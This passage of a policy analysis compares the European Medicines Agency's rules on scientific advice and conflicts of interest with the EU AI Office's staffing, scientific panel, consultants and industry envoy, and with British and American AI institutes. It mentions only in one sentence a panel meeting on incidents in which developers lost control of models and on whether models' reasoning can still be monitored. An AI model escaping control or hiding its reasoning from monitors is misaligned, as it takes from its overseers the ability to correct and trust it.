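| Received and followed advice | 88 | 74 | 84% |
| Received advice but did not follow it | 30 | 13 | 43% |
| Received advice, compliance not assessed | 25 | 19 | 76% |

The figures for companies without advice, and for those whose compliance was not assessed, come from subtracting the published numbers.

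Companies that received advice did only slightly better than companies that did not. Those that followed the advice did much better than those that ignored it, and those that ignored it did much worse than companies that had never asked. If advice worked only by improving trials, companies that ignored it should do no worse than companies that never asked. Companies may be more likely to seek advice when their medicine is difficult to test, which could explain part of this gap.

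### Better trials, better companies or biased judges

Advice probably improves trials. Hofer and colleagues classed 79 of 118 trial designs (67%) as unacceptable when companies first sought advice. Fifty companies then changed their designs as recommended, and 86% of them won approval, about the same as the 84% among companies whose designs were acceptable from the start and stayed that way. Only 41% of the 29 that did not make the recommended changes won approval. A rigorous trial can also expose a weak medicine before the company applies, so medicines that reach EMA after such a trial are more likely to succeed.

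The companies that follow advice may also be better at developing medicines. Regnström summarised an earlier analysis of applications decided between 2004 and 2007, which found that larger companies were much more likely to win approval. They also asked for advice more often, and 84% of those that received it followed it, compared with 25% of small companies. Following advice was still associated with approval after the analysis adjusted for company size, but size is only a rough measure of competence.

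Hofer and colleagues found that EMA raised an average of 9.6 major objections per application when companies had not followed the advice and 5.2 when they had. The gap was widest for objections about manufacturing quality and laboratory or animal studies (4.3 against 1.6). The researchers had judged compliance only on the design of trials in patients, and better trial design cannot explain fewer objections of these kinds. Companies that did not follow the advice therefore seem to have had weaker applications in general.

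Bias among assessors would also lead to more approvals for companies that follow advice. Assessors may favour trials that follow their committee's advice over those that do not. Some of this would be deliberate, because EMA requires companies to justify departures from its advice. In preliminary figures presented by EMA, companies that followed advice had 9.6 times the odds of approval, even after the analysis allowed for company size and a score for the strength of the clinical evidence. If advice helped only by producing better evidence, allowing for that evidence should have removed most of the difference. But the margin of error ran from 1.2 to 78, and the score may have missed much of what assessors cared about. The researchers also classified compliance in retrospect, and someone who knows that an application failed may be more likely to conclude that the company ignored the advice.

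EMA's 15% figure therefore cannot show how much advice helps, or whether advising companies compromises its judgement.

### What would tell them apart

The overlap that concerned the Ombudsman would allow a much better test. When only one of the two rapporteurs has advised the company, researchers could compare the two teams' first reports. Bias would be likely if former advisers regularly raised fewer objections than the other rapporteur where the company had followed their advice, and more where it had not. Differences between companies or trials could not explain this pattern, since both teams judge the same application. At the rate of 2017 and 2018, ten years would yield roughly 90 such cases. EMA has the reports and knows who the coordinators were, but outsiders would need it to release both.

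This test would miss any loyalty that the whole CHMP feels towards advice it has adopted. To detect that, researchers could look at medicines that the FDA judged on the same trials without having advised on them, and check whether EMA was more favourable where companies had followed its advice. They could also follow medicines after approval. If bias lets weak medicines through, medicines approved after the company followed EMA's advice should later have more safety problems, or prove less effective, than comparable medicines approved without that advice.

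Separating the effect of better trials from the effect of better companies requires comparing medicines from the same company that did and did not receive advice. Most large companies may now have too few medicines without advice for this to work.

### What the public can see

EMA keeps its advice confidential while a company develops a medicine and while EMA assesses it. Each month it publishes a list that gives little more than the type of substance, the condition and the broad topics. The list for February 2026 covers 96 advice letters, including one about an unnamed chemical for treating hyperuricaemia, an excess of uric acid in the blood (EMA, 2026).

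More becomes public after authorisation. Since January 2019, EMA's assessment reports have summarised the company's questions and the main points of the advice, and stated whether the company followed it. Earlier reports recorded only that the company had asked for advice. Anyone can request the full letter, and EMA decides case by case whether to release it. EMA told the Ombudsman that it could in principle name the coordinators, except on controversial subjects such as animal testing. Its current description of what it publishes does not mention names.

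Companies and public authorities told the Ombudsman that this was enough. They argued that publishing advice before authorisation would reveal commercial secrets to competitors and discourage companies from asking for it. Some also claimed that the advice belongs to the company. Campaign groups and academics wanted EMA to attach the advice to the public assessment report, so that outsiders could see when companies had asked for exemptions from published guidelines and other researchers could learn from the advice.

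The objection about secrets is strong before authorisation and much weaker afterwards, when EMA publishes the clinical trial results too. Some secrets remain, for example if the company is still testing the medicine for another disease, but EMA could black out those passages. Publishing summaries does not seem to have deterred companies from seeking advice so far, since EMA started more advice procedures in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of any of the previous four years. Full publication might deter more of them. But releasing letters only on request seems a poor substitute, since Boesen and colleagues waited nearly three years for EMA's first documents on its experts' interests.

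Prescrire argues in *EMA’s opaque advice to drug companies* (Prescrire International, 2018) that a public regulator should set standards for trials in detailed public guidelines, not in private advice to individual companies. Public guidelines treat all companies equally, and anyone can criticise them. But EMA may have no guideline yet for a new kind of medicine, and it says advice is most useful in such cases. EMA also uses the advice it has given to update its guidelines. Publishing every advice letter after the medicine is authorised would meet part of Prescrire's objection and still let companies ask about problems that no guideline covers.

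### The 2026 reform

The EU has adopted a major reform of its medicines legislation. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), the European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, and the new regulation and directive enter into force on 23 December. Most provisions will apply only from December 2028.

The change to scientific advice that Gravanis described to industry representatives in July 2026 will let other EU authorities and public bodies contribute, for example when a question also involves chemicals or food. This may help with a common complaint, reported in *Challenges and ongoing initiatives towards better integrated EU scientific advice*, that companies sometimes receive conflicting recommendations from different European bodies. The change does not affect when the public can read the advice, or whether an adviser may later judge the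 medicine. EMA's 2025 rule on rapporteurs deals with the adviser's later role, but EMA wrote that rule itself and could weaken it without asking Parliament.

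## Who works for, advises and meets today's AI oversight offices?

EMA can usually find a rapporteur who did not advise the company, because national agencies across Europe supply it with assessors. The AI Office has no comparable network for general-purpose AI models. About 70 of its own officials do most of the work, with help from 60 outside experts, hired consultants and the developers. How well it can resist capture depends largely on who these people are and what ties they have to industry.

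### A small staff with two tasks

The AI Office is a directorate in the Commission's department for digital policy. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), it had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, the team that deals with the most advanced models. A month earlier Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the safety team had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement.

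The European Commission also wants the AI Office to foster innovation and help Europe reap the economic benefits of AI. Virkkunen is therefore responsible both for enforcing the law against AI companies and for helping an AI industry grow in Europe. Officials might go easy on a European developer to help the industry grow. Rules on personal conflicts of interest cannot prevent this, because it could happen even if the company had never approached the officials and none of them had any tie to it.

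The Commission had only proposed adding 38 posts to the AI Office when news reports in the summer of 2026 gave the impression that the office was already growing. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described an expansion by 38 people as enforcement began. The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The European Commission's recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), estimates about 40 openings during 2027, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel them.

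The two enforcement teams had 71 people between them when the recruitment began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Filling all 40 posts would bring them to 111, still well short of what some observers think necessary. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in these teams. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

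Staff numbers affect independence as well as speed. A team too small to run its own tests has to rely on the developer's documents and explanations, which is how Wagner's "information capture" begins.

### Recruiting and keeping experts

The AI Office has struggled to hire. In the autumn of 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low rates, while technical staff at the leading developers can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Only EU citizens can apply, and the office faces political pressure to balance nationalities. Many of the best European specialists had already moved to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris.

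The AI Office's most important technical posts stayed empty for at least a year. Its AI safety team had no head from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (MLex). Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser to the office closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant a year later. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, now holds it.

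Some early recruits came from the industry or from other governments' AI bodies. Simon Möller joined the safety team from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In 2025, at least two people left the AI Office for the British institute. The AI Office lost expertise when they left, but its knowledge did not go to a company.

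The posts planned for 2027 could make departures to industry more likely. Their contracts last one year and the Commission can extend them to a total of six, so anyone who takes one will need another job afterwards. EMA's scientists have faced the same problem, but AI specialists can expect a much larger pay rise if they leave for a company. Article 16 covers departing AI specialists, as it does EMA's staff.

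Whether that prospect makes officials softer or tougher may depend on who can see their work. Much of the AI Office's work consists of private talks and confidential documents, so its officials' position is more like that of the American patent examiners than that of the securities lawyers.

On recruits from industry, the notice states only that the jobs are subject to conflict-of-interest rules. As the campaign group The Good Lobby (2026) points out, the EU Staff Regulations bar officials from dealing with matters in which they have a personal interest, including a financial one, that could impair their independence. This should keep an official who owns Google shares away from Google's models, but it is less clear what the regulations require of someone who left Google last year and sold the shares. EMA's three-year rule for its recruits settles such cases.

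### Who may join the scientific panel

The scientific panel raises alerts about systemic risks, advises the AI Office and national authorities, and helps develop methods for testing models. The Commission appointed its members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. According to the Commission, most work at universities and the rest at public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society groups. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

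The panel has no seats for industry representatives. Companies instead sit with academics and campaign groups on a separate Advisory Forum, which the Commission set up at the same time (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). The AI Office can therefore hear companies' views, openly identified as such, without giving companies a vote on technical advice.

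The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the main independence rule. During their term, experts on the scientific panel may not be employed by a company that supplies AI systems of any kind or builds general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also applies this condition on the day a candidate applies, but leaves out the words about affecting independence. Read literally, that would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot, so the regulation's wording is the more sensible guide.

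It also gives the Commission some discretion in cases like that of the Spanish university hospital whose staff a court wrongly treated as drug company employees. Under the AI Act, a university that releases its own AI system can be a provider. If the Commission had to exclude everyone who works at such a university, it could lose many of the people best qualified to judge AI models.

Candidates must declare any job, consultancy, advisory role or research funding from the past five years that involved an organisation with an interest in the panel's work. They must also declare current investments of more than €10,000 in one such organisation, or 5% of its votes, as well as relevant patents and family members' interests. None of these interests automatically disqualifies a candidate. The Commission examines each declaration and can refuse the candidate, exclude them from certain meetings or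 votes, or decide that there is no conflict.

| Tie to a company | Member of EMA's CHMP | Member of the AI scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Current job | No role at EMA | Not eligible |
| Job that ended a year ago | May not assess the company's medicines | Must declare it; the Commission decides |
| Current shares | No role at EMA | Must declare holdings above the threshold; the Commission decides |
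| Current company grant to the expert's institution | May discuss and vote, but not lead on the company's medicines | Must declare it; the Commission decides |
| Close relative employed by the company | May not assess the company's medicines | Must declare it if it could seem to undermine independence; the Commission decides |

The panel's rules are therefore strict about current work but flexible about everything else. A researcher could apply the day after leaving a developer and keep shares in the company, if the Commission saw no conflict. An expert with €9,000 in each of five AI companies would not have to declare any of it under the question about investments.

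There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. Few people outside the leading developers have worked on training the largest models, and a three-year cooling-off period would exclude those with the most recent knowledge in a field that changes within months. The Commission also wanted people with industry experience on the panel. By judging each case separately, it can accept a former engineer but exclude them from work on their old employer's models.

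Outsiders cannot easily check how the Commission uses its discretion. It has published the experts' names, CVs and declarations, as the regulation requires. But the regulation does not require it to publish its decisions about declared interests, so a reader may learn that an expert used to work for a developer but not whether the expert can help evaluate its models. EMA, by contrast, bases its restrictions on a published table. The Commission also keeps declarations public only while the expert serves, and it asks search engines not to list them.

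Unlike EMA's Policy 0044, the declaration form requires candidates to state whether in the past five years they gave expert testimony for an organisation in a legal or political process, or held a position in which they defended an opinion on the panel's subject. The panel includes people from civil society groups, some of which campaign for strict AI rules. A developer facing an unfavourable finding might well complain about them, as the makers of lecanemab did about EMA's experts. The form at least reveals such positions in advance, but the Commission still has to decide when a strong opinion becomes a conflict of interest.

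### How independent the panel is of the Commission

The regulation protects the panel from developers much more than from the Commission. The Commission selects the members, appoints the chair on their recommendation, and decides with the chair who works on each task. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the panel's secretariat, which identifies and manages conflicts of interest.

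Panel members can prepare an alert about a dangerous model on their own initiative, and a simple majority of the panel can send it to the AI Office. This is a valuable safeguard if the office is reluctant to investigate. However, the regulation provides for payment only when the AI Office has requested the work, so an expert may spend weeks on an unwelcome alert without being paid. If the panel needs information from a developer, the expert leading the task needs the support of a third of the members, and the AI Office can still refuse to request the information. The office must consider the developer's trade secrets when it decides.

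Abate is the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, and in November 2026 the Commission still listed him as a member of the panel. His two roles tie the panel closely to the AI Office, though not to industry. The panel's alerts are most useful when the AI Office has overlooked something, and a member who helps to direct the Office's scientific work may find it awkward to vote for such an alert. The Commission could avoid this problem by keeping him out of votes on alerts.

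One of the regulation's rules deals directly with the problem that the Ombudsman found at EMA. If the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must consider whether the appointment could affect the member's impartiality in any work they are already doing for the panel and, if so, give that work to someone else. EMA did not write a comparable rule for its rapporteurs until 2025.

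On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, on whether people can still monitor how models reason and act, and on AI systems that improve themselves. The panel's advice will be a better test of its independence than its rules. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions unless they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

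### Consultants and the code of practice

The AI Office also buys expertise from private firms, which has caused one of the two main disputes about its independence. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary document that shows developers how they can comply with the AI Act. It then hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting.

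Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, took the matter to the European Ombudsman in 2025. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups argued both consultancies had a commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone had announced in 2023 that it would help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, the year the drafting began. Intellera belongs to the Accenture group, which earns substantial revenue from selling generative AI services. The Commission's tender required contractors to have no conflicting interests that could harm their work, so the groups said the Commission should have rejected both firms.

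They had also published a report claiming that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. The Commission denied that these companies had better access than others.

The complaint makes a stronger case that the consultancies had a conflict of interest than that they influenced the code. They earn money when businesses adopt AI, and strict rules could slow adoption. EMA would not let a drug company's consultant sit on its committees, and advice on rules for a whole industry calls for more care, since a weak rule benefits every company at once. But the 13 experts were responsible for the text, and the firms had a supporting role. Technology companies also complained that drafts were too restrictive, which would be surprising if they had controlled the process. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, critics would have to show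 that the consultants changed a particular passage and that the change moved the code away from the public interest.

An AI Office with more staff would need consultants less. Large consultancies with technical knowledge of AI usually partner with AI companies, so rules that exclude conflicted firms are harder to follow when an agency lacks the people to do the work itself.

### The envoy from Siemens

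The second dispute concerns an adviser to the politicians above the AI Office. In June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of the German engineering company Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. He advises Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and will write a report with recommendations. His remit includes data centres, computer chips, large language models and how to reconcile innovation with EU legislation, according to *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. He is unpaid and serves until 31 March 2027.

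The Commission said it had assessed Snabe's outside activities before the appointment and found no conflict of interest. He agreed to suspend his roles on the advisory board of Google Cloud and the board of C3.ai, an American company that sells AI software to businesses. The Commission also mentioned safeguards for when he returns to industry, but gave no details when journalists asked (Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026)).

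The Good Lobby and three other groups, including Transparency International EU, asked the Commission to revoke the appointment. They pointed out that Siemens had lobbied to narrow the AI Act and spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. They said American financial filings showed that Snabe still owned C3.ai shares worth over $4 million. He also sat on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment to data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with stakes in Nvidia, Amazon and Alibaba. The Commission did not mention any of these three interests in its announcement.

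Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament also objected, asking the Commission to publish Snabe's declaration of interests and its full conflict assessment (Bertuzzi (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*). Haeck (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*, wrote that Siemens had helped to secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules only weeks earlier.

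The Commission says Snabe's job has nothing to do with enforcement. "The special adviser that was appointed is there for the other side," its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, meaning innovation rather than regulation. The Commission also argued that he had a depth of experience not readily available among its own staff. This is a serious argument, because someone who has never run an industrial company may not know why factories are slow to adopt AI. Snabe's industrial background is also public, since he chairs Siemens, so his advice may be less dangerous than that of an apparently neutral expert whose interests nobody knows.

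The defence would be stronger if his remit excluded legislation. Virkkunen receives his advice and is also politically responsible for the AI Office, so he can influence the conditions under which its officials work without speaking to them. Drug companies took a similar route in the Relenza case. Suspending two board roles also does little about his shares, whose value can depend on the policies he recommends. If EMA's rules for committee members applied, the shares alone would rule him out.

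The Commission did not answer the groups' letter, and on 10 September 2026 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into its silence and asked it to reply (MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026)). Transparency International EU welcomed the inquiry and again called for Snabe's removal (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), dated 12 November, covers the four groups' complaint about the alleged conflict itself and about the Commission's transparency.

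The Ombudsman has made a critical finding before, concluding in 2015 that the Commission had failed to address concerns about a conflict of interest when it made the German politician Edmund Stoiber a special adviser. The Commission could answer its critics most simply by publishing the assessment it says it carried out.

### Talks with developers

The AI Office deals with developers all the time, as EMA does with drug companies, but less formally than in EMA's scientific advice procedure. An official told Soares that the office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Much of their discussion is about the code of practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

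Developers that signed the safety chapter promise to send the AI Office a report on the risks of each new systemic-risk model, normally by the time they release it. The AI Office can therefore learn about a model and ask questions early. Before August 2026, however, it could only ask for access to models. During that period, Anthropic's Mythos model, whose abilities had raised doubts about the EU's technical capacity, prompted a question to Virkkunen in the European Parliament. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to the model.

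The AI Office has no published equivalent of EMA's rule separating advisers from judges. Its recruitment notice describes technology specialists whose tasks may include engaging with companies, evaluating their models and investigating possible breaches of the AI Act. One official could spend a year helping a developer improve its safety tests and then have to decide whether those tests were good enough. The official may hesitate to criticise a method they recommended, as a coordinator might at EMA. Separating the two roles would be difficult with so few staff, but the office could at least record who advised the developer and put someone else in charge of any investigation.

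Some outsiders want the AI Office to rely less on dialogue. Before its enforcement powers began, researchers and campaign groups wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was among those behind the letter, thinks that the first three to six months will set the tone for years and that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The EU also faces pressure not to enforce its rules. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July 2026, President Donald Trump accused it of robbing American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". An AI Office official who preferred another meeting to a formal case might be responding to that threat rather than to anything a developer had done.

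The AI Office does have sources that developers do not control. It has opened one confidential channel where people who work with developers can report breaches, and another for businesses that build on developers' models. These channels may matter as much as the conflict-of-interest rules, because an employee can reveal a problem that a developer has left out of its documents.

### The British and American institutes

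The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both founded in 2023, at first made hiring people with experience at leading AI companies a performance target, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. Within three months, the British institute had recruited people with a combined 50 years of such experience. The American one hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety.

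By August 2025 the British institute had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. Geoffrey Irving had come from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Leung later also advised the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer. The institute can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, compared it to a start-up inside government.

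| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main role | Enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models | Tests and researches advanced models | Tests models and develops standards |
| Power to fine developers | Yes, through the Commission | No | No |
| Access to models | Can demand it since August 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who can join | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs | Mostly US citizens, as in most federal jobs |

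Neither institute can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model, so a recruit from OpenAI has fewer opportunities to do OpenAI a favour than an official who can open a case against it. But the recruit may still judge the company's safety tests too kindly or share its view of which dangers are worth testing. Kwak's account of cultural capture applies here, because the recruit can sympathise with former colleagues without having any official power.

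General civil service rules cover staff in both countries. For up to two years after they leave, British civil servants may need permission to take an outside job. American law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they have an exemption. Federal ethics rules also generally keep new recruits away from specific matters involving their former employer for one year, much less than EMA's three. These rules cover all kinds of officials and were not designed for a small field in which a handful of companies employ most of the experts.

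The institutes' other weak point is access. In August 2024 the American institute, which then had "Safety" in its name, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The two institutes then jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results.

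Voluntary access let governments examine models before any law required it, and it may encourage franker conversations than an investigation would. But a developer that can withdraw its cooperation has leverage over the testers. An institute that publishes a damaging report may worry about losing access to the next model, and the developer can also decide how long testers get and which version of a model they see. This resembles fee dependence, except that the institute relies on the company for access instead of money. EMA does not have this problem, because a company that withholds data will not get its medicine approved.

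Rules for the institutes' staff also do not cover the politicians and advisers around them. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as Prime Minister, now advises Anthropic. So does Matt Clifford, whom Sunak hired to shape the government's AI policy. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* called Clifford a lobbyist with the mobile phone number of every senior politician and official who matters. Clifford said he joined because of Anthropic's beliefs. Neither man tested models, but their contacts could be more valuable to a developer than those of an engineer who did.

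## Where does the comparison between medicines and AI hold?

EMA's record can guide the AI Office only where the two regulators face similar pressures. Most writers who compare drugs with AI models study the American FDA instead of EMA, and ask whether a model should need approval before release. Their work also helps identify what protects medicines regulators from capture and whether AI oversight has an equivalent.

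### What the two fields share

Medicines regulators and AI regulators both need the maker's information to judge a product. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that AI developers usually keep their training data, model designs and training methods private, so a regulator may have to work from a limited number of noisy test results.

Experts are scarce in both fields, which pushes regulators towards people who also work for the industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, reports that the consultancy McKinsey advised the FDA on opioid policy while companies were paying the firm to help them sell opioids. The complaint about the consultants on the AI code of practice concerned a similar double role.

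In both fields, a single regulatory decision can also be worth a great deal of money. A drug earns nothing in a market where regulators refuse it, and an AI developer that has to withdraw a model may lose the return on a very large investment.

Medicines and AI regulators both face pressure to be quick, but for different reasons. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* recounts that the FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. Experts estimate that delays with this family of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. AI developers more often appeal to national rivalry, telling American policymakers that regulation would help China win an "AI arms race", according to Wei and colleagues. Nobody can estimate the harm from delaying an AI model the way doctors can for a drug,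 so AI regulators will find it harder to tell when a developer is exaggerating that harm.

### Where they differ

| Feature | Medicines | General-purpose AI models | Effect on the risk of capture at the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Yes | No | Higher, because delay suits the developer |
| Agreed test | Randomised trial | None yet | Higher, because companies can shape the test |
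| Number of companies | Many | A handful lead the field | Higher through jobs and access, but favours are easier to notice |
| Expertise outside industry | Large | Small, and short of computing power | Higher, because officials depend on companies' knowledge |
| Pace of change | Years | Months | Mixed |

A new medicine needs approval before release. The drug company earns nothing from it until the regulator decides, so it has good reason to hand over data and answer questions. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American research group that favours stronger regulation, traces the FDA's power to its control over market entry and notes that this power weakens once a drug is on sale. The AI Office starts in that weaker position, because a developer can keep selling a model throughout a dispute about it and may lose nothing by answering slowly until the Commission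 imposes a fine or restriction. This makes corrosive capture more likely, since officials can favour a developer by delaying a case.

The lack of an approval stage also removes some risks. Expensive approval can protect established companies from competitors, a danger that Stigler described. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that drug trials costing tens of millions of dollars leave the field to large corporations. The AI Office cannot protect established developers in this way. It also has no approval deadline that might tempt officials to let a doubtful product through.

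Before a drug trial starts, the company and the regulator can agree on the outcome that will count as success, such as a fall in blood pressure. Makers of general-purpose models rarely promise anything so specific. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) argues that there is no settled science for assessing the most advanced models. Models reach the top scores on existing tests, results often come without a margin of error, and a certificate is soon out of date if the system changes.

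The lack of a standard for testing AI makes capture more likely, because whoever chooses the test can influence the result. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they know far more than officials. It also makes capture harder to prove. Critics can check an EMA decision against the agency's published guidelines on trials, but to challenge the AI Office they would first have to establish what an adequate test is.

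Medicines regulation also began without agreed tests. American law did not require substantial evidence that a new drug works until 1962, and the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that the FDA learned what to ask for by reviewing one application after another. AI regulators could learn in the same way. The risk to their independence is greatest while test methods are still being developed, as it was when drug companies held half the votes in the international council that set the tests for new drugs.

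Fewer companies dominate AI than medicines. No drug company pays enough of EMA's budget to have much leverage over it. In AI, a few developers build the leading models, so an official can easily guess who a future employer might be, and losing one company's cooperation matters more. The AI Now Institute identifies a further conflict of interest. Testing a large model takes a great deal of computing power, and the main American suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell AI products that a regulator would have to oversee. EMA does not have this conflict because it assesses trial results and does not need to rent an applicant's laboratory.

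Having only a few developers to oversee also helps the regulator. Each case is prominent enough for journalists and rival companies to follow, which makes it riskier for the regulator to do a developer a favour. The developers also disagree with each other, as their different responses to the code of practice showed.

**Expertise outside industry.** Thousands of doctors who have never worked for a drug company can judge whether a treatment helps their patients. The AI Now Institute describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for an FDA-approved drug. Few people who use AI models have comparable knowledge or a professional duty to the people affected.

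Universities do not fully make up for this. Academics often need a company's computing power to study large models, and interviewees told Wei and colleagues that this can steer research towards questions useful to the company. Officials who turn to academics for a second opinion may therefore hear from people who depend on the same developers. This makes capture more likely, both through the information officials receive and through a shared outlook. Medicine differs only in degree, though, since many medical academics also rely on company money. The Commission also filled its scientific panel without appointing anyone employed by a developer.

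**Pace of change.** A medicine usually contains the same active substance for as long as it is on sale, but AI developers replace their models within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 30 models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Six of them had appeared in the previous two months. That rate would produce 36 a year, close to the 39 or so new drugs that EMA approves annually. EMA can spread its reviews across national agencies, but the AI Office has no such network, and a model may be obsolete before the Office's small staff finish examining it.

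AI changes quickly, so older knowledge loses its value and officials depend more on people who have just left a developer. But rapid change also limits the damage from any one favour, because an official who was too lenient about a model will face a similar question a few months later, with evidence of how that model behaved.

### How AI companies influence policy

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy specialists about how the industry influences policy in the United States. Most of the specialists were American, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Interviewees named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, in 15 interviews, lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in ten, and withholding or selecting information in nine. In seven, they mentioned the status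 of industry figures, whom officials may admire or assume to be the only real experts.

EMA's main safeguards would do little about most of these channels. A declaration of interests can reveal an adviser's consultancy fee, but not that a company persuaded officials to worry about one danger and ignore another. However, the figures come from a small, non-random sample and show what informed observers noticed, not how much each channel changed policy.

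Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for protection from competition. It uses this point in arguing against a central AI regulator, which it expects to face pressure from groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and the media. These groups could push the regulator to be too strict, which is a different problem from capture by AI companies.

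The interviews also offer some evidence about Europe. A policy executive at a think tank said that industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the Commission held in 2023. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act that would have benefited the company. Interviewees said less about lenient enforcement, probably because nobody was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose models. Enforcing those rules is now the AI Office's job, so the study offers little guidance on the stage where the office is most exposed.

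Wei and colleagues also noted that many companies are more supportive of regulation in public than in private. Two years later, in April 2026, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made the same complaint about OpenAI. She told The Guardian that one of its policy papers sounded favourable to oversight, although the company had successfully lobbied for an administration that opposed regulation.

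An American order on AI safety soon provided a test case. In May 2026 the White House called off its signing about three hours before the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that the order, which gave the government no mandatory powers, "couldn't survive a few last-minute calls". In June President Trump signed a version that gave the government up to 30 days to review a new model before release, down from 90 in the earlier draft, and kept the review voluntary (Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026)).

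The change suited developers, but Trump said he was worried about losing the American lead over China. To show regulatory capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would need evidence that companies caused the change and that the public interest required a longer review.

### Should AI models need approval, as drugs do?

The Ada Lovelace Institute based its case for approval on interviews with 20 experts and a comparison with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It concluded that general-purpose models were at least as complex as those devices, less familiar, and potentially as dangerous, so developers should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Its historical example is thalidomide, which the FDA refused to approve in the 1960s and which left about 20,000 children worldwide with deformities. The delay in approving propranolol and the early sale of thalidomide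 both did harm, so neither case settles how cautious an AI regulator should be.

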